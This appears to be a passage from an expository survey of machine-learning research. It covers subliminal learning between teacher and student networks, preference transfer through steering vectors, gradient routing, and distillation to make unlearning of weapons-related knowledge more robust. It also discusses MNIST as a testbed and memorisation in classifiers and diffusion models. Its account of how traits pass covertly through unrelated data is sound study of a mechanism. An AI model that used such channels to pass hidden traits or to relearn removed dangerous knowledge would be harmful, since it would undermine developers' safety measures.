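Cloud's group proved a theorem for the case where both networks start from the same weights and take one small step. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given noise image, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ.

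The student's loss is half the squared difference. One gradient step of size η changes its weights by

δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. To compare this step with the teacher's, multiply the changes in each weight and add up the products:

δ · Δ = η |JΔ|².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it can't be negative, and the student's step never points away from the teacher's. At worst the step is perpendicular, which happens only if the teacher's training left the extra outputs for this image unchanged. The same argument holds when averaging over a batch of images.

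For example, suppose a network has two weights and one extra output, whose value rises by 2 per unit of the first weight and falls by 1 per unit of the second. If the teacher's weights changed by (0.3, 0.1), its output rose by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.1, −0.05). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the sum of the products of their corresponding weight changes is 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025, which is positive.

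*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument in terms of distance. The step changes the squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's by |δ|² − 2δ · Δ, so if δ · Δ is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. In the example, the squared distance falls from 0.1 to 0.0625.

If the teacher's change Δ was one gradient step on the digit loss, it points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. Any small student step δ with a positive δ · Δ then also lowers the digit loss, even though the student never trains on digits.

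The argument makes several assumptions:

- **The same starting weights.** Otherwise the difference between the two networks' outputs mostly reflects their two random starts, not what the teacher has learned.
- **A small change in the teacher.** The extra outputs must change roughly in proportion to the weights.
- **One small step of plain gradient descent by the student.** Kitkana and Arora used Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, and this can break the guarantee. If the teacher in the example had moved by (0.3, 0.4), plain gradient descent would still give a positive sum. Adam's first step would raise the first weight and lower the second by about the same amount a, and the sum would be 0.3a − 0.4a, which is negative.

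The theorem also doesn't establish how large the improvement is. A step almost perpendicular to the teacher's is consistent with the theorem but might hardly improve the student's accuracy.

### Hundreds of steps

In the actual experiment, the teacher takes about 245 steps and the student about 295. The student leaves the shared starting point after its first step, and the derivatives in J change as its weights change. The teacher's total movement is also no longer a gradient of the digit loss.

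Li and colleagues split the effect of a later student step on a digit image into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's training on that same image and keeps the sum-of-squares form, so it still helps. The second comes from the change in the derivatives since the start, and the third from the teacher's training on other images. Either of the last two can have the opposite effect. The researchers argue that these two parts act like noise and average out over many steps, but they assume this rather than prove it.

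At each step of the student's training, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the matching loss with the gradient of the digit loss on 10,000 real digits kept out of the teacher's training. The two gradients were less than 90 degrees apart on 78 per cent of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, which corresponds to an angle of 89.6 degrees. Two random directions among 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative, so the agreement is small but larger than expected by chance.

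To test whether this slight agreement matters, they subtracted the part of the matching gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two gradients agreed. The student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before, but its average accuracy on digits fell from 55.3 to 10.1 per cent. At a cosine of 0.0075, the subtracted part accounts for less than 0.01 per cent of a step's progress on the matching loss.

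This is good evidence that the agreement drives the learning, but Kitkana and Arora removed only the helpful parts of the steps and left the harmful ones. The student's digit loss rose well above that of the ordinary student, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from harmful parts that nothing offset. Removing both would be a cleaner test.

The argument also predicts that students will learn less well when the teacher moves too far from its starting weights. Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which compares simulated quantum networks with ordinary ones. They trained MLP teachers with different step sizes, and the students' accuracy first rose and then fell as the teachers moved further. Accuracy starts low because a teacher that has hardly moved gives its student little to learn, and it falls later because the teacher has left the region where its outputs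 change in proportion to its weights.

### How much passes through the extra outputs

With three extra outputs, the student has to learn to separate ten digits from very little information. Li and colleagues analysed this with a kernel, which here measures how much training on one input changes the network's outputs for another. For one step by each network, the change in the student's digit logits is approximately

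−η η_T M Mᵀ g,

where η and η_T are the student's and teacher's step sizes and g is the derivative of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit logits. M has a row for each digit and a column for each extra output. Each entry measures how much a change to the hidden layers that raises the extra output on the noise image also raises the digit logit on the real image. M Mᵀ has the same sum-of-squares property as before, so the change can't go against −g, the direction that favours the correct digit.

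With one extra output, M has one column, so a noise image can change the ten digit logits in only one fixed proportion. More outputs allow more independent changes. In the group's experiments, accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs increased from one, then levelled off somewhere between five and ten. Even with 100 extra outputs, students reached no more than about 83 per cent accuracy, well below their teacher.

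*zroe1's Shortform* offers a similar explanation, which it describes as speculative. Three extra outputs teach the student about three directions that it lacked at the start, and its unchanged digit weights can make some use of them. In zroe1's plot of the last hidden layer, about as many directions stood out clearly from an untrained network as there were extra outputs.

However, the limit applies to each noise image, not to training as a whole. Different images activate different hidden units, so even a single output can provide new information with each image. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) trained students on one extra output with up to 8.2 million noise images per epoch, and accuracy peaked at about 83 per cent. With 1,000 images per epoch, accuracy levelled off at about 29 per cent however many outputs they added.

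Students also learned less when Li's group trained them to match the extra outputs on MNIST images instead of noise, and less still on digits with shuffled pixels or one grey image repeated throughout. The group argues that noise works better because it varies in every direction and so tests more of what the teacher has learned. The type of noise that works depends on the architecture, though. Brockers and colleagues had to use smooth, cloud-like noise for CNN students because independent random pixels did not reliably activate the filters.

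Zhang and Chen replaced the extra outputs with ordinary ones. They trained a network on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then made a teacher by training a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only the teacher's digit logits on digit images. With an MLP of four hidden units, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41 per cent as often as its teacher did. The effect shrank in wider MLPs and was close to zero in two CNNs. A student can therefore share its teacher's initial weights without picking up everything the teacher has learned.

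### Different hidden layers

The theorem shows that shared initial weights are enough for one small step, but not whether they are necessary. Brockers and colleagues examined this by giving the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time.

The student learned more slowly when both hidden layers had new weights, but it still classified digits well above chance if it had enough extra outputs. It learned very little when the extra outputs had new weights, and it stayed at chance when the digit outputs had new weights. An MLP teacher could even teach a CNN student, as long as the two had the same output weights.

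This also explains why the student with different initial weights failed in Li's control. Its hidden layer and output weights were both different. Li and colleagues conclude that shared initial weights are strictly necessary, but their control can't show which weights matter.

The one-step argument doesn't apply to a student with different hidden layers, because the student's weights don't start near the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues give another explanation for how such a student learns. Each extra output is a fixed weighted sum of the teacher's 256 hidden activations. In general, 256 different sums would be enough to work out every activation, just as two equations determine two unknowns. A student that reproduces enough of these sums on enough noise images must develop a representation similar to the teacher's, whatever its weights. If this similarity extends from noise to digits,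 output weights that work for the teacher also work for the student.

Sharing all the initial weights isn't always enough, either. When the group widened the last hidden layer to as many as about 10,000 units, the teacher remained accurate but the student's accuracy collapsed, mainly because the student's weights for the extra outputs drifted away from the teacher's during training. Keeping those weights fixed greatly slowed the decline.

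### Preferences as steering vectors

Blank and colleagues looked for the mechanism in language models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The group computed one for cats by taking the model's average activations under the instruction to love cats and subtracting its average activations under a neutral instruction.

They then kept the instruction but removed this vector from the teacher's activations while it generated number lists. Students trained on those lists hardly acquired the preference. Students did acquire it when the lists came from a teacher with the vector added and no instruction. Training had also shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction as the vector, and reversing this shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

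The account also helps to predict which preferences will pass to a student. Across 16 animals, students generally came to prefer those that the vector made the original model favour more strongly (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, the vector had no effect on the original model's answers, and none of these preferences passed to a student. Removing the vector from a student left part of the preference in place, so the group doesn't claim that the vector explains everything.

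Changing the biases in an MLP is a simple counterpart to adding a steering vector, because it shifts the units' sums by the same amounts whatever the input. Blank and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment but trained only the student's biases, and the student's accuracy stayed near 10 per cent.

This result makes sense because a preference is different from a skill. A constant shift can make a model say "cat" more often in answer to many questions, but a network has to respond differently to different images to tell a 3 from an 8. Cloud's first MNIST version used a bias towards "0", which is closer to a preference for cats, so a student that trained only its bias parameters might well have learned it.

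### One effect, more than one mechanism

The two versions also need different training. Blank and colleagues found that plain SGD was enough for the MLP, but their language models needed an optimiser such as Adam. Another group reported success with plain SGD after tuning it, but Blank's group could not reproduce that result. The language models also needed LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the preference weakens or disappears if the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differ between training and testing. The MNIST classifier has no equivalent of these instructions.

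Researchers also disagree about what information the numbers carry. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates the data. On this view, the student can recover the preference from the changes in the numbers only if its internal structure nearly matches the teacher's. This would explain why shuffling the numbers within an answer destroys the effect.

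*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes 56 students trained on numbers from teachers that had instructions about an animal, a colour or another topic. In 53 of the students, the representations of unrelated images moved closer to that topic. For owls and the colour crimson, the shift was about the same whether the teacher was told to love the topic, hate it or just think about it. The attitude affected only the students' answers. Students of teachers told to love crimson named it as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the teachers were told to hate it. The numbers apparently convey the topic more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it.

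Li and colleagues argue that their kernel account also covers language models. In their experiments, students trained on random numbers from a teacher that preferred cats named cats in 90.8 per cent of answers, compared with 34.3 per cent for students trained on the teacher's answers to medical questions. This matches the MLP result, in which noise images worked better than digits. However, medical questions may leave the teacher less freedom in what to write, which would weaken the effect under almost any account.

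The MNIST experiment by Cloud's group showed, as intended, that subliminal learning isn't peculiar to language models, but it didn't show that the mechanism is the same in image classifiers. The one-step theorem applies to any network that meets its conditions, but it doesn't specify which parts of the teacher's behaviour the student will pick up, or how. A constant shift in activations explains much of the effect in language models and almost none of it in the digit classifier. Even among digit classifiers, students with the teacher's hidden layers and students with new ones seem to learn in different ways.

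The difference matters for anyone trying to prevent the effect. Yanagisawa and colleagues reported in 2025 that liminal training suppressed the effect in small language models. This method penalises the student early in training for moving away from its original outputs, then gradually removes the penalty. When Kitkana and Arora tried it on the MNIST student, the student learned more slowly at first but caught up as the penalty faded, and average accuracy still reached 49 per cent.

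## When a result holds for other networks and other data

Subliminal learning occurs in both digit classifiers and language models, though apparently through different mechanisms. Other effects found in small classifiers shrink or disappear when the network or the data change. Researchers would like to predict which results will carry over, and Alex Cloud has proposed a rule of thumb for methods.

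### The case for testing on MNIST

In *Omniscaling to MNIST*, Cloud writes that when he hears of a new machine-learning idea, he asks whether he could apply it to MNIST. He rejects the idea if he can't, or if the experiment fails. If the experiment succeeds, he goes on to more realistic tests. The rule assumes that good ideas "omniscale", meaning they work for every model size, kind of data and way of training.

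One argument for testing methods on small image classifiers is that MNIST experiments helped to establish convolutional networks, dropout, the Adam optimiser and several kinds of image generator. Another is that future AI systems may differ from today's language models. A method that relies on a quirk of current models could then stop working, and a method that also works on a digit classifier is less likely to rely on such a quirk.

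The historical list leaves out ideas that worked on MNIST but led to nothing further. Cloud himself says that some MNIST research may have fitted a toy problem too closely, and that much of it now looks irrelevant to language models.

He also says that the omniscaling assumption is false. A good learner exploits patterns specific to its data, and language has structure that MNIST lacks, such as discrete symbols and enormous variety. Studying some subjects, such as introspection or AI systems that do AI research, requires large models. He expects his rule to be less useful if powerful AI comes from scaling up today's language models, because researchers could then get evidence directly from those models.

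The reader who fears that testing on MNIST will lead researchers to reject good ideas also warns that many ideas work only on MNIST and other easy datasets, such as CIFAR. This reader would use MNIST mostly to check that a program isn't badly broken. Someone replying in the same discussion recommends Fashion-MNIST or Tiny ImageNet instead.

Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would work in language models. If 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90 pass the MNIST test, 8 of the remaining 35 ideas, or 23 per cent, would work. The test more than doubles the share of good ideas but rejects two good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the pass rates for good and bad ideas, and Cloud doesn't estimate either.

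We can't estimate these rates from published examples, because researchers are more likely to write up successes than failures. If they described only the eight ideas that worked at both scales, MNIST would look like a perfect predictor. Cloud's examples have this weakness, but two are detailed enough to compare results on MNIST with results in language models.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control which part of a network learns from which examples. Ordinary training can change every weight in response to every example. Gradient routing multiplies the derivatives that pass back through chosen units by a number that depends on the example. If the number is 1, the weights leading into the unit change as usual. If it is 0, the example doesn't change those weights through that unit. The network still uses all its units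 to compute its outputs.

The group first tried this on an MNIST autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into an encoding and then reconstructs the image from it. The encoding had 32 numbers. The group trained the first 16 only on digits 0 to 4, and the other 16 only on digits 5 to 9. A penalty on large values pushed unneeded numbers toward zero.

To check the split, the researchers trained a separate decoder on each half, keeping the encoding fixed. The decoder for the second half could reconstruct digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. The result hardly varied over 20 runs. This is surprising because an ordinary encoding learned from only one set of digits also works well for the other.

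For language models, the group aimed to remove an ability by deleting the part of the network that held it. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, 20 per cent of which contained words such as "forest" or "tree". They added units to the network, steered much of the learning from selected words in the forest stories into them, and deleted these units after training. Briefly training the model on the other stories then repaired some of the damage.

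When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed more of the ability than retraining a model without the labelled stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which units that learn from labelled forest stories also help to predict unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from the unlabelled stories. The method also made the model worse at predicting other stories. When all the forest stories had labels, retraining without them gave the model that was hardest to teach about forests again.

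Absorption is the main reason to prefer gradient routing to filtering the data, but the MNIST experiment could not have revealed it because every digit had a label. The experiment showed only that a network can keep two kinds of information apart.

The separation was also less clean in a larger model, a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology, but by 1.94 on general text. The group then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on dangerous biology, but only 0.03 above it on general text. The method had therefore removed some knowledge of virology in particular, though only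 after a repair that the MNIST autoencoder did not need. The group says results depend heavily on which data, units and mask values one chooses.

### Distillation after unlearning

Unlearning methods train a model to lose an ability, such as knowing how to make weapons. Cloud's colleagues had found on MNIST that a classifier could imitate a network that had never seen the digits 2 to 9 and still relearn those digits quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether the same was true of language models.

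Researchers trained one language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The MNIST finding held for a different type of network and two new kinds of data.

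A third model, also trained to match the English-only model but starting from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on it. Lee and colleagues based a remedy on this result, applying an unlearning method first and then distilling the resulting model into a new network. The new network copies its teacher's behaviour without inheriting the teacher's ability to relearn the removed material easily. This fits the subliminal-learning control, in which a student whose initial weights differed from its teacher's learned no digits from it.

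In practice, nobody has an ideal model to imitate, so the group used three standard unlearning methods to make the teacher. Distillation slowed relearning with all three. In arithmetic, it helped least after a method that had unlearned poorly. That method's teacher was 62 per cent accurate on the sums it should keep and 6.8 per cent accurate on those it should forget, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the best method.

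Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the group also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random weights.

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 restarts it from scratch. A larger α slowed relearning but made the repair take more computation. At its strongest setting, the method produced a network that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining took.

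The advantage was smaller in Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons, and again the treated model relearned it more slowly. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and rival methods struck a similar balance between removing some knowledge and keeping the rest. The group suspects that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training. They also used an α of 0.25, compared with 0.6 in the main comparison on small models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model's size.

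### What is different about language models

Small classifiers memorise rare images after many passes over the data, but large language models usually train on each text only a few times, so they may not memorise a rare fact that appears in only one document. They are more likely to memorise text that appears in many copies, because each copy adds another pass.

They also don't fit their training data completely, whereas most results on double descent, neural collapse and the volume of weight space concern networks that do, or nearly do. With text, a complete fit can be impossible. The opening "Once upon a time" in Wu and Papyan's stories, for example, leads to a comma only about three-quarters of the time. If one other token made up the remaining quarter, the lowest possible average loss at this point would be

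−0.75 × ln 0.75 − 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 0.56,

however many parameters the model had. Results from networks that fit everything are more likely to apply when someone trains a language model for many passes on a small dataset.

Classes in text are very unbalanced, and there can be more of them than dimensions in the representation. This breaks the conditions of the neural collapse theorem, so its predictions about the geometry of the last layer are less reliable for text. Feldman's long-tail theory, however, might suit text better than digits, which include few rare cases.

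Finally, developers usually pretrain a language model on general text and then fine-tune it on narrower data, while most small classifiers start from random weights. Conclusions about which solution training will find may therefore not carry over. Shah's networks, for example, kept some of their reliance on complex features when they started from weights that already used them. Fine-tuning also makes behaviour a poor guide to what a model contains, as Lee's Korean experiment showed. But the difference makes the MNIST result on subliminal learning more relevant, because fine-tuned copies of one model share their starting weights.

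### Small tables of data

Researchers can test the same doubts with less computation by changing the data and keeping the networks small. In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018), Olson, Wyner and Berk pointed out that the usual evidence was narrow. At two leading conferences in 2017, more than half of the accepted papers that mentioned neural networks in the title or abstract used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. All four are large sets of images with balanced classes and few wrong labels.

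Olson and colleagues instead used 116 tables of data from fields such as credit scoring, health and ecology. Half of the tables had about 600 training examples or fewer. They trained the same MLP, with ten hidden layers of 100 units, on every table without tuning. It had 155 parameters per training example on average, and without regularisation it typically fitted its training data perfectly within a few dozen epochs.

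A random forest of 500 decision trees, trained on each table for comparison, was more accurate than the unregularised network on 72 of the 116 tables, with an average lead of 2.4 percentage points. Dropout reduced the lead to 1.5 points. Large networks can therefore generalise well from a few hundred noisy examples, so the puzzle isn't confined to clean images. But the forest's lead was smallest on tables with the most predictable labels, so label noise seems to reduce a network's accuracy more than a forest's.

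Olson and colleagues also propose an explanation for generalisation. On an artificial task with 400 noisy points, they split one trained network's output into eight parts that added up to the original. Each part fitted every training point by itself and was right on 79 to 82 per cent of new points, while the whole network was right on 85 per cent. The parts made partly different mistakes, so adding them together cancelled some of them, as in an ensemble. They could not always find such a split in networks with few hidden layers, so this can't explain generalisation in every network.

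### Arithmetic with wrong answers

In arithmetic, unlike in a table of health records, the exact rule behind the labels is known. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with one hidden layer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used half of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums as training examples and labelled some of these with wrong answers.

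Double descent appeared here too, with several activation functions and with the optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon, the last of which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024 for hidden layers. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to wider networks, as expected if the threshold depends on fitting the training data completely.

Another version of the network supports this more directly. Liu and Lu forced it to ignore the order of the two numbers, so that it gave the same answer to 3 + 5 as to 5 + 3. If the noisy training set has different answers for the two, the network can't fit both, however wide it is. It never reaches the threshold, and making it wider didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

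The most striking result came from training with 80 per cent of the answers wrong. Each sum still had a 20 per cent chance of being given its correct answer, compared with about 0.7 per cent for each wrong answer. But each sum appeared only once, so the network couldn't pick the most common answer among copies and had to find the rule that connects different sums.

Judged by its outputs, the network had mostly failed to learn the rule. Liu and Lu found that each hidden unit's weights varied in a wave-like pattern across the numbers 0 to 112. When they kept only the strongest wave in each unit, the network was almost perfect on new sums. The original network had learned the rule, but the parts that fitted the wrong answers had kept it from showing in the outputs.

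Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes also recovered information that image classifiers were not using. The recovery in arithmetic is far more complete, but it relies on knowing that the problem can be solved with waves. Accuracy improved much less when Liu and Lu instead selected whole units by a general measure of strength. Researchers have no comparable formula for recognising a frog in a photograph, so the near-perfect accuracy probably won't carry over to photographs even if the mechanism does.

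### Models that generate images

A classifier can fit its whole training set and still generalise, but a diffusion model, which generates images, cannot. For a diffusion model, generalising means producing pictures that are new and realistic. The model learns to remove noise from training images, then makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. If it fitted its training data perfectly, it would produce copies of the training images.

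Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 to study how they shift from generating good new images to copying their training images. They had trouble finding a setup that showed both behaviours with the compute available. Models trained on very few images soon copied them and never generated good new ones, while models trained on many generated good images but didn't start copying before the compute ran out. Marion and Wu settled on 2,048 to 16,384 training images and models with 3 to 201 million parameters.

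The time until copying began was proportional to the number of training images. At that rate, copying would take 625 times as long to begin on ImageNet's 1.28 million images as on 2,048. Marion and Wu consider this the main reason large diffusion models rarely memorise, since developers stop training long before that point. Larger models started copying sooner but also made better pictures beforehand.

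Two familiar tools from classifier research failed when applied to a model that generates images. Marion and Wu measured how far the generated pictures were, as a group, from the training images and from test images. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the model went from producing new pictures to copying training images, so this version of the generalisation gap could not detect memorisation. Both distances also fell, rose and fell again during training. This looked like double descent, except that in ordinary double descent the training error doesn't rise. The cause is unknown, and the effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, so a result from CIFAR-10 can fail to hold even for other photographs.

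Results about which images a network memorises did carry over. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that one model can copy some training images and produce new pictures elsewhere. Their theory uses the probability p that a random image falls within a fixed distance of a given point. With P training images, the point has P × p expected neighbours. For images with very many pixels, the theory predicts copying where this number is below one and new pictures where it is above one.

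Consistent with this, diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of celebrities mostly copied isolated training images, and they copied more from classes whose images varied more. Feldman's theory puts the dividing line in the same place, at kinds of image that make up about one in n of all images, where n is the number of training images. But a classifier that memorises a photograph of a rare owl may then recognise another such owl, while a diffusion model that memorises it only reproduces the photograph.

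### Infrared images of tissue

Simplicity bias can also do harm when nobody designed the images to contain two cues. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared ResNet-50s trained from scratch on two kinds of image of the same slices of prostate tissue. One was an ordinary colour image of stained tissue, which pathologists use to look for tumours. The other was an infrared image with ten channels, which carry information about the tissue's chemistry. The networks were tested on new patients.

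| Training images | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Infrared | 87.6 | 76.4 |
| Stained images computed from infrared | 89.5 | 83.2 |

The last row shows that the infrared images contained enough information, but the classifier trained directly on them failed to use it. When a network translated the infrared images into imitations of the stained images, a classifier trained on the imitations did almost as well as one trained on real stained images.

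To find out what the infrared network did use, Oh and colleagues replaced each image with its average in every channel, which removes all shapes and textures, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained tissue but by less than half a point on infrared images. The infrared network had relied almost entirely on the average spectrum and learned nothing useful about the structure of the tissue. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, because the spectrum is an easy cue that predicts the label fairly well. Established methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem.

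This is stronger evidence that the bias matters in practice than the result for joined digits and vehicles, though it comes from one organ and one type of infrared microscope. It also shows how a failure can go unnoticed, since an accuracy of 76 per cent looks respectable to anyone who hasn't seen the result for stained tissue. Oh and colleagues argue that such failures are more common than people think, because researchers tend to compare their networks with weak alternatives and to publish what worked.

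### Checking one claim step by step

The claim that networks learn regular patterns before wrong labels is worth checking more fully because the evidence conflicts. Arpit's and Kubo's groups found this order, but Liu and Lu found the reverse at the very start of training. In their arithmetic networks, and in a three-layer network on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly before accuracy on the correct ones. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every step instead of small batches.

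**It helps to name the property that a claim relies on.** The usual explanation of how networks learn despite wrong labels is that updates from correct labels add up, while those from scattered wrong labels cancel. Batch size shouldn't affect this, because a full-batch step is the average of the small-batch steps that could be taken from the same weights, so something else must be involved. One possibility is how often the network has trained on each wrong label. After 200 steps with batches of 100, an MNIST network has trained on a third of the 60,000 images once each, whereas after 200 full-batch steps it has trained on every wrong label 200 times.

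**The test should vary only that property.** A researcher could give 40 per cent of the MNIST images wrong labels and train the same MLP with batches of 100, 1,000 and 60,000, using one optimiser and many seeds. The measurements should come every few steps, because measuring once per epoch would miss a reversal within the first epoch. If the order changes with batch size, the claim holds only for small batches. If it doesn't, the researcher should vary the optimiser next, since Liu and Lu mostly used Adam and its relatives. A separate run could test the cancelling explanation by labelling 40 per cent of the 3s as "8". If the explanation is right, the network should learn that error early.

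A repeat of the test should use a second architecture, such as a ResNet, and train it first on the same MNIST images and only then on CIFAR-10. If the network and the images change together, either change could explain a different result.

A researcher could test the claim at a larger scale by corrupting some of the facts in a language model's training text, for example by giving some countries the wrong capital. In a single pass over the text, the model might learn the general pattern and never memorise the errors, so there would be no order to observe. The researcher would therefore have to repeat the corrupted sentences 1, 10 and 100 times in different runs and record when the model starts to reproduce the wrong capitals. If that takes 100 repetitions, the second half of the claim has little bearing on facts that a model reads once.
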